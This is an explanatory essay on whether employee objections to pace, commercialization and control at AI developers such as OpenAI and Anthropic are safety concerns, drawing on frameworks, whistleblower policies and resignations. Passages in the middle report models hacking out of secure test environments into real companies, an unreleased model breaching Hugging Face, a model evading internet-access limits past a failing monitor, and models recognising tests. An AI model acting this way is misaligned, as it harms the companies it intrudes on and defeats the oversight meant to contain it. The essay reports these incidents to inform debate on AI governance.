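# Are disputes over pace and commercialization at AI companies safety concerns?

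## What is disputed and why the label matters

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some of the people who work at these companies object that their employers release models too quickly, put products ahead of research, or have let the wrong people gain control. People disagree about how to classify these objections. Some call them safety concerns and want companies to treat them much as they would treat a report of a dangerous model. Others call them disagreements about strategy and would count them separately or not at all.

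Much of the argument concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) recounts that the company began as a nonprofit committed to developing AI safely and for the public good. OpenAI has since moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

### From a finished model to a release

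A model's developers know only part of what it can do, so they test it before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of ability that might lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

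Staff first run automated tests. For each test, they choose in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG may decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it may ask for slower and more expensive work, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

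If the model has crossed a "High" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that reduce the risk far enough before releasing it. A "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. The safeguards might be training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse, or limiting access. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how well these work and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends release, more testing, or stronger safeguards.

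OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members and can make decisions without them. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ranks above the CEO and can require safeguards or halt a release.

Anthropic's arrangement is similar on this point. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and how to proceed with deployment. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. So at both companies the chief executive is responsible for revenue and launch dates, and also has the main say on how much risk is acceptable. A good deal of staff dissent is about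 one person holding both responsibilities.

### Why a company might count dissent

A risk indicator is a measure a company tracks because a change in it suggests that risk is rising or falling. The obvious indicators are technical, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) treats a model's measured capabilities as the most important. It also gives a reason to listen to staff. People several levels below senior management create and observe much of the risk, but they have an incentive to pass on good news and hold back bad news, so executives may hear only a small fraction of what they need. A complaint that reaches executives anyway therefore carries some information. Because testers know they have run out of time before any customer does, a complaint may also be a leading indicator, meaning one that changes before harm occurs.

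OpenAI already uses staff reports for one narrow purpose, detecting safety incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* names employee escalation as a means of detection, alongside automated monitoring and user feedback. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that pose large-scale risks, goes further and lists signs of a healthy risk culture. These include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that staff actively use.

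Active use of a reporting channel is a good sign. If a company received five reports last quarter and twenty this quarter, either something has gone wrong or people have started to trust the channel, and the total doesn't show which. It would help to know what the fifteen extra reports are about. If they all concern one model's safeguards, that would be a reason to examine the model. Complaints about the launch calendar need a different response, and people disagree about what it should be.

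Most developers have written little about any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve developers and gave eight of them 10% or less on risk culture. The grades cover only the documents, so a company with good habits and a sparse framework would also score poorly.

### Three removes from harm

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on June 1 and three employees write to management.

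- One complains about the model: it failed this test. It broke into a practice network in 30 attempts out of 100, and the company had set the limit at 10.
- Another complains about the process: managers cut the test short. The plan allowed four weeks, then the launch date moved forward, and the testers got nine days.
- The last complains about structure: nobody who could stop the release is still in charge. The two executives with the power to halt a launch have left, and the head of sales has taken over their duties.

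A colleague can check the complaint about the model by rerunning the test. The complaint about the process is just as easy to confirm, since the dates are in the calendar, but confirming it doesn't establish that anyone is in danger, because the missing nineteen days might have turned up nothing. People may agree on the facts behind the complaint about structure, but judging the danger requires guessing how the head of sales will respond to a bad result that might be a year away.

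A complaint that is a step further removed from harm rests on one more assumption, but it also applies more widely. The failed test concerns one model, whereas the missing veto affects every model the company makes until someone restores it. Suppose the missing veto adds a 2% chance, at each release, that a dangerous model gets out which the departed executives would have caught. Over 20 releases, if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* put OpenAI's model updates at more than 20 in the year to February 2026, though many of those were presumably small. The 2% is invented, and no one has a good way to measure the real figure, so complaints about structure are much harder to verify than a failed test, even though they may matter more.

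A **safety objection** is a complaint that a particular model, test or safeguard creates or hides a danger to people. A **strategic objection** is a complaint about what the company builds, how fast, for whom, or under whose control. The complaint about the failed test is clearly a safety objection, as the one about the missing veto is clearly strategic. The complaint about the shortened test is both, because it concerns a particular test and the schedule that cut it short. OpenAI appears to class such cases as safety concerns, because it includes gaps in its launch processes among the examples of safety concerns it gives staff.

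In practice, complaints tend to combine several concerns, which makes them hard to classify. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Goldman (2024) interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI*, objected to the loss of safety researchers, the turn toward products and the concentration of power at the top. According to Tech Brew, the people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in February 2026 had reasons ranging from advertising in ChatGPT to pressure to set aside their values.

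### Three claims that people run together

"Pace is a safety issue" can mean at least three things.

The claim that disputes over pace and commercialization are safety concerns can be *causal*, meaning that pace and commercial pressure change the level of risk. Commercial pressure here means the push from revenue targets, investors and rivals to release sooner or spend less on safeguards. The claim can also be about *classification*, meaning that such disputes therefore belong in the safety category, or about *procedure*, meaning that they should trigger the company's safety channels and legal protection for whoever raises them.

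Developers themselves accept some version of the causal claim. Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Campos and colleagues advise companies to do most of their risk work before the final training run, partly because an approaching release date creates pressure to compromise on safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed down on safety grounds. It had stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

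However, the pause is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI paused after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and preliminary signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. It was taking time to deal with findings about particular systems. Someone who wants to keep strategy and safety apart can support that without accepting that a faster schedule raises risk when there are no such findings.

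Even if the causal claim is entirely true, the other two don't follow from it. A cut in fuel duty puts more cars on the road and so very likely raises the number of deaths, but it would be odd to file a complaint about fuel duty as a crash report. Likewise, an employee might believe that her company's launch schedule endangers people and still want arguments about the schedule counted separately, so that a jump in the safety count is a reliable sign that a model needs checking. She might also doubt that an investigator could do much with those arguments, since an investigator can find out whether somebody skipped a test but has no special expertise in whether the company should launch in June or September.

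The claims about classification and procedure are also independent of each other. A company could include schedule disputes in its quarterly safety figures without opening a case on any of them. An employee can also have a formal route for a complaint that nobody calls a safety matter. For example, OpenAI tells its staff that they may report possible breaches of fiduciary duty (the duty of those who run a company to act in its interests rather than their own) to California's attorney general.

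### What hangs on the label

A lot depends on whether disputes over pace and commercialization count as safety concerns, as OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) shows. The policy recognizes two kinds of concern. *Misconduct* is a breach of law or company rules, or a workplace hazard. An *AI safety concern* is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society.

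The label affects how OpenAI handles a report. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews the people involved, and the person who reported it can normally expect an update within 30 days. A safety concern gets a lighter process. The Compliance team, which oversees both kinds of report, consults experts and asks whether the right decision makers have enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. So people who want pace recognized as a safety concern may gain less from the label than they expect. The line between the two categories is also unclear. OpenAI lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but treats an *intentional* violation of a safety policy as misconduct, so the process for the shortened test could depend on whether a manager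 knew the rule.

The label also affects what the board sees. Compliance, with its experts, can pass a safety concern up to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC. It can also conclude that the concern is really about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Compliance can always reach that conclusion about a strategic objection, because a launch date is a business decision and the CEO is the appropriate person to make it. The objection can then end there without reaching the SSC. Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on reports that the company has broken its scaling policy, whether or not those reports are substantiated. It also sends the board and the Trust staff feedback on its Risk Reports, which are its periodic public assessments of how dangerous its models are. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company is moving too fast therefore has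 a fairly sure way to reach the board if she can present her point as a flaw in a Risk Report, and a much less certain one if she can't.

Protection is the least clear of the three. OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, which it defines as reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The employee who wrote about the missing veto would have to show that she met one of those two conditions. She probably could, since "could pose a risk of harm" is broad wording, and OpenAI also promises in general terms to protect internal disagreement. But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that internal policies create no legally enforceable rights unless they explicitly grant them and the employment contract doesn't revoke them. Whether her letter would be a protected disclosure, a report that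 the law forbids employers to punish, depends on statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that such statutes generally favor public employees over private ones, and private companies build most of these models.

People fall roughly into three camps on this question. The first holds that pace, money and control determine how every later test and safeguard turns out, so an objection to them is a safety concern even when no particular model has failed. The second holds that these may well affect risk but are judgments about strategy, and that companies should record them separately so that a safety report keeps a definite meaning. The third holds that speed and revenue make AI safer. This is close to the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has long argued, Axios reports, that releasing AI to the public early is the best way to find and correct its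 flaws.

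## The case that pace, money and structure are safety matters

People who count these disputes as safety concerns point out that staff need time, computing power and patient managers to test a model, study why it behaves as it does and build safeguards. A company that rushes, or that moves money from research into products, does less of this work, which they argue makes both its current and future models more dangerous. Two people who left OpenAI criticized how the company operated, without reporting a defective model. David Robinson, who resigned from its safety team in the fall of 2026, wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). Jan Leike, who left in May 2024, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI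 researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024).

The argument runs like this:

1. The harm a powerful AI system might do depends on how well its developer understands and guards it when it is in use.
2. The developer's speed, its budgets and the people who control it decide how well it does that.
3. So an objection to the speed, the budgets or the people in control is an objection about risk.

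"In use" includes the developer's own experiments, since a model can do damage before any customer touches it.

The conclusion is a little too broad. An engineer may want a later launch because she is exhausted or because the product is buggy, and neither reason has much to do with danger. The argument covers only objections that haste, tight budgets or the wrong leaders weaken testing and safeguards. Even then, it supports only the causal claim, and the former employees seldom argue for the claim about classification. They offer evidence for the premises, based partly on what they saw at work and partly on what they expect to happen.

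### How well developers understand their models

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can build its own successors. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake, according to Stanciuc's summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

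Two of his former colleagues replied in public, and their replies support premise 1 more strongly than his posts did. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Nobody can check his probability estimate, but since he works on this problem, he is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan.

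Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also replied, stressing that he spoke only for himself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align them. Marks knows the state of these methods from his own work. He also pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

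Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models know when someone is testing them and think about it, and he called this a daily fact of working with them. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave with a customer.

Hubinger's testimony shows that developers understand their models poorly, but not that a slower or better-funded safety program would change that. That could be true at any pace because the science is hard, and Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

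According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic formally answered that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. OpenAI declined to comment, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said extreme caution was needed at this moment. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei had just published an essay in favor of pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting training. Coxon had suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. So by mid-September Amodei and Coxon largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about how much to slow down and who should decide.

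### Money for safety research

Leike's account is the best evidence on budgets. He co-led Superalignment, a team that OpenAI created in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power) to do its research. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week.

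Compute matters because researchers test an alignment method largely by training and running models with it. If an experiment takes 1,000 chip-days, a team with 100 chips finishes it in ten days. A team with 10 chips needs more than three months, and by then the company may be training a different model. Giving the team fewer chips therefore has much the same effect as speeding up the launch schedule, because the team finishes fewer experiments before the next model is released. This is one reason people who make this case seldom separate complaints about money from complaints about pace.

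Leike knew firsthand whether his team got the computing power it needed, and Fortune later reported that it never received the promised share. His broader claim, that safety had become a lower priority than products across the company, is a judgment informed by long-running disagreements with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. He did not identify a released model that was more dangerous as a result. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote in a joint post that it was fine if meeting their safety bar delayed releases.

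Salib, a law professor, thought the departures themselves were a warning sign. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI risk, so people who took the risk seriously would leave only if the company had abandoned its support for safety work. That inference is weaker evidence than Leike's own complaint.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month and continued similar research, so he gave up less by leaving than Salib supposed. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left OpenAI the same week as Leike without any public complaint, and wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial advanced AI.

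The pursuit of revenue also affects safety. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and to keep them from influencing answers, but according to Tech Brew, Hitzig expected the pursuit of revenue to gradually weaken those promises. She made this forecast just as the ads were arriving. The harm she feared, to people who had confided in a chatbot, is much smaller than the mass casualties in the Preparedness Framework, but the same argument about incentives applies to both.

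### Who can speak and who decides

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that governance structures companies design for themselves are not enough to change this. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

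The letter's signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. The signers wanted anyone who noticed a problem with a model to be able to report it, though none of their requests concerns a particular model.

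Some of the letter's signers knew about the obstacles first-hand. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or else lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused to make that promise. OpenAI dropped the requirement shortly before the letter appeared. It responded to the letter by saying that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had an anonymous hotline for staff.

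The claim that a company's own governance can't restrain it is an opinion, but the signers had a recent example in mind. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman, citing a lack of trust in his candor. He returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025), and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. A board that can't keep a chief executive out after firing him may also struggle to make him cancel a launch. But much of the pressure to bring Altman back came from staff, so employees don't always favor caution. Former OpenAI employees later made the argument about control in a court brief opposing the company's restructuring.

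Control also includes who runs the safety teams. Gizmodo lists many departures and dissolved teams at OpenAI. The leader of its "AGI readiness" work left in October 2024, and in February 2026 the company disbanded Mission Alignment, which seems to have been Superalignment's successor. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that research leaders for each kind of risk all reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Turnover on this scale would worry most people who depend on a safety team, but changes in staff and structure don't show whether the company is testing its models less thoroughly.

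### Speed

More people have objected to speed than to anything else, though few of them have described its effects from experience. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. A person can support having such tools without wanting to use them yet.

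The July letter is a strategic objection because it is about how fast the whole industry moves. A company that counted only complaints about particular models, tests and safeguards would leave it out. The number of signatures shows that the worry is common among people who build these systems, but we can't tell from a signature whether the signer has seen a deadline compromise a test or has only read widely shared essays about the risk.

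Nolan describes the companies' response as mixed. Partly because of concerns like these, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without authorization. But OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI before Coxon did, wrote in January 2025 that no developer has a solution to alignment, and that the faster they race, the less likely anyone is to find one in time. This connects pace to Hubinger's admission. If alignment research proceeds at roughly the same rate however fast models improve, every month cut from the development of more capable models leaves a month less to find a plan. That assumption is the argument's weak point, because alignment researchers also learn from more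 capable models and use them in their work, so faster development might speed up alignment research too.

Coxon's reasoning was about behavior inside the company. He told Axios that under pressure to race, "you have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he had been there only four months, so his claim about corner-cutting is a prediction. He seems to have been sincere, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

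Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized Coxon for offering no documents, no examples and no project that anyone could shut down. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company. Coxon's defenders can answer that his claim was about the race itself, which no leaked email would prove or disprove. That is partly fair, but he had no example of a skipped step, and even one would have turned his prediction into evidence for premise 2.

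Marks came closer to describing how pressure works. He said that companies keep building despite their fears because of commercial pressure and worry about less responsible competitors. As a team leader, he can report how his colleagues explain their choices, which bears on why Anthropic continues at all, but his account doesn't establish that the pressure has weakened any safeguard. MPR News reports that Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic thereby conceded that the two can conflict, which is a good part of premise 2's claim about pace.

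### Robinson's complaint about culture

David Robinson was much better placed than Coxon to see how speed affects a launch. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that sprinting from one launch to the next had left the company taking too little care. Of these witnesses, he gives the most direct support to the claim that pace affects how well OpenAI guards its models.

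Robinson criticized iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear in use. He called it trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Altman and others defend the practice as the best way to find flaws. Robinson replies that it works only while failures are small enough to learn from.

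The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) summarizes Robinson's account of the summer's failures at OpenAI. An unreleased OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face without anyone at the company knowing. OpenAI then tightened its controls, but a model in training got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, which it should have done. Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written of a real risk that humans would soon irreversibly lose control of AI. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, a developer has to get things nearly right the first time, because it may not get a second try.

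These incidents only partly fit his argument. They happened during training and testing, so slowing public releases alone would not have prevented them. They are evidence against hasty development and weak containment, and his criticism covers them only if it extends beyond the timing of releases.

Robinson agreed with other departing employees that AI companies are not careful enough, but he thought the problem went deeper than any particular rule or law. He believed that Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme self-confidence, whereas dangerous technology calls for humility. In all his time at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. He wanted AI companies to adopt "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear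 power plants*), so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone built much stronger models. He knows first-hand whom he met at work, but his view that a nuclear plant's methods would suit an AI company is an opinion.

Leike had raised the same theme in 2024, when he urged his former colleagues to change the culture. Robinson's complaint is entirely about culture, which makes it very hard to file as a report of a specific violation. He might have no broken rule to cite, since his complaint would stand even if OpenAI had followed every line of the framework he helped draft. The complaint also covers every model and a period of three and a half years. He could not name a culprit either, because he described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices.

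Robinson could have filed a report about the monitor that failed to shut down a model, and it would have been a good safety objection. An engineer would then have fixed the monitor, but Robinson would still have expected another failure elsewhere, for the same reasons.

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening the security of its research systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). In the same week, it shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, which is some evidence that its culture doesn't always put the launch first. Robinson could reply that he would expect a company in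 a hurry to have a model fail its tests just before launch, and that nuclear engineers try not to depend on the last check.

Some online commenters were more interested in his finances and proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how much of its stock they own and have sold, 爱范儿 reports. Disclosure might change how far a reader trusts his judgment of the culture, but it would not affect whether the monitor failed or whether OpenAI's safety staff include anyone who has worked at a nuclear plant.

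## The case for keeping safety and strategy apart

People who favor separation want every safety report to be something a company can check and act on. OpenAI could close a report about the faulty monitor once the monitor worked. Someone can believe everything Robinson wrote about the company's culture and still want it handled separately, because nobody could determine when OpenAI had become humble enough to resolve the complaint.

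### Nearly everything affects risk

Speed, budgets and leadership may change how dangerous a company's models are, but so do many other decisions. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of whatever it threatens (the exposure) and by how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. Almost anything an AI company does changes at least one of these. Halving the price of a chatbot brings in more users and so raises the exposure. Advertising it to teenagers brings in users who are more easily hurt by bad advice. Moving the office might lead the security team's best engineer to quit. If a safety concern were defined as anything that affects risk, an employee who objected to any of these decisions would have raised one, and calling the objection a safety concern would convey very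 little about what was wrong.

Some people in government use the word "safety" almost this broadly. In a 2024 letter to OpenAI, U.S. senators asked whether the public could trust the safety and security of the company's systems, and they counted its governance structure, employment practices and fidelity to its mission as part of that trust.

The senators had a reason to mention employment practices, though. In May 2024 the public had learned that OpenAI demanded promises of silence from departing staff. People who have just left are among the few who might know about a dangerous model, so a clause in an employment contract that silences them can help a company hide one.

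A company could also write a narrower definition that still covers pace, by asking the objector to name the test or safeguard that a decision weakens and explain how. An objection to the shortened test would easily meet that requirement. The complaint that nobody with the power to stop a release is still in charge would meet it too, because that power is itself a safeguard. An objection to the price cut would fail. Robinson's point about humility is a close call, but OpenAI's Compliance team already makes calls like that. The overbreadth argument is therefore a good reason to reject a careless definition, but a weak reason to leave pace out altogether.

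### Agreeing about the danger and not about the date

Suppose two directors of an AI company agree that delaying a model by six months would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, but would also hold up some new medical treatments by six months. Because the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, waiting is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as getting the treatments late. One director thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad and votes to wait, while the other thinks it would be 50 times as bad and votes to launch.

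When people at an AI company agree about a model but disagree about pace or commercialization, further testing would not settle their dispute. They disagree about values, so the safety team would have nothing to investigate.

Anthropic's chief executive reasons partly in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) weighs the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years against the dangers of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and losing control of AI systems. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives AI's benefits as one of his reasons. Coxon had a similar view of the danger but was readier to accept a halt.

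But real disputes about pace are seldom as simple as the one between the two directors, who agreed on how much a six-month delay would improve safety. The effect of a delay is one of the things people in the field argue about most. Two researchers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and disagree completely about how a delay would change it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees, arguing in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He and Amodei may also weigh the benefits of cures against the risk of catastrophe differently, but much of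 their disagreement is about how hard alignment is, a question that evidence can help answer.

The value of waiting can also change as models do. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the second essay, his opposition to a pause also depends on his belief that developers can build AI safely, and he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If an Anthropic employee objected to the company's pace because she had evidence against that belief, it would be strange to treat her objection as only a preference.

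A judgment about values can also be a safety matter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines harm as severe once it reaches a certain death toll or dollar loss. Someone at OpenAI had to choose those thresholds, because no experiment produced them.

### Six reports among sixty

The argument from dilution is statistical and doesn't depend on how anyone defines safety. To use illustrative numbers, a company's staff might raise 60 objections in a typical quarter. Six are reports of a hazard, such as a failed test or a broken safeguard, and the other 54 are about schedules, budgets, products and control. Then something goes wrong with the models and the hazard reports double.

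| What the company counts | Typical quarter | After hazard reports double | Ordinary variation | Chance of a count this high if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objections | 60 | 66 | about 8 | about 24% |
| Hazard reports only | 6 | 12 | about 2.4 | about 2% |

The figures in the last two columns hold if reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Such counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average. For an average of 60 that is about 7.7, so a rise of 6 is well within the normal range. A company that counted everything would see a total of 66 or more about once a year by chance alone, and its managers would be right to ignore it. They would have more reason to look into 12 hazard reports, because with an average of 6, a count that high would occur by chance in only about one quarter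 out of 50, or roughly once in twelve years.

The reports are probably not fully independent, because colleagues talk to each other and two people who saw the same test fail may both report it. If every incident produced exactly two reports, the narrow count would ordinarily vary by about 3.5 rather than 2.4, and a rise from 6 to 12 would be less remarkable. Strategic objections probably cluster far more, because a reorganization or a resignation can set off dozens in a week. That clustering makes the total even noisier, which helps the case for a separate count.

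But the first sign of trouble may not be a hazard report. Suppose 20 of the 54 other complaints are about managers cutting testing short, and that number rises to 40 when the company brings several launches forward. Hazard reports stay at 6 and might even fall, since testers with less time find fewer problems. The narrow count would then look normal or slightly better while the company was learning less about its models. The total would rise from 60 to 80, an increase of more than two and a half times its ordinary variation, so the company could notice a problem that it would miss by tracking only hazard reports.

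So each count can miss something that the other would show, and a company that sorted its complaints more finely could track both. Someone at the company could also read all sixty letters from a quarter in an afternoon, and would notice six more reports of failed tests without statistical analysis. Dilution matters most to people who see only the totals, such as a board with a one-page summary or a regulator comparing several companies.

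### Who leaves and who keeps quiet

Much of the public evidence about pace comes from people who resigned, and they aren't a random sample of staff. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 100 think it is moving too fast. In one year, 20 of those 100 resign, along with 18 of the other 900. Critics are a tenth of the staff but more than half of the people leaving, so a reporter who interviewed only those who left would greatly overestimate how many employees think the company is moving too fast.

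Some of those who leave also join competitors. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports OpenAI's reply that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". OpenAI had already accused Musk of using "bad-faith tactics" to slow its business for his own benefit. Advocates of separation don't want to make it easier for a rival to gain sympathy, and perhaps a legal advantage, by describing a commercial grievance as a safety concern.

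One of the twelve, Todor Markov, worked at Anthropic by then. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His employer and his savings gave him opposing incentives, which shows how little an outsider learns by guessing at motives. The companies' motives are open to suspicion too. Benthall points out that the latest warnings about extinction came just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that such warnings attract investment. Dismissing claims because of motive alone would rule out almost everyone in these disputes.

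Marcus deals with Coxon more sensibly. He rejects the attacks on Coxon's character, which included false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported suggestion that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus accepts that Coxon can say what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because he worked at both. But he doesn't think Coxon has special knowledge of how a machine would wipe out humanity, and he thinks Coxon is wrong about the prospect.

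People who still work at these companies are a partial check on the bias among those who left. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, who had not resigned, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". She also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The survey did not select for people who had quit an AI company in protest. Its results suggest that worry about the danger is common, though they don't show how many researchers would support a slower schedule.

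There is also a bias in the other direction, because money can keep people quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements, which Kokotajlo refused to sign, are the clearest example. *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces a statement in which Kokotajlo said it was clear that refusing would cost him his vested equity within 60 days. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the amount at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo and his wife thought hard about it and decided his freedom to speak mattered more.

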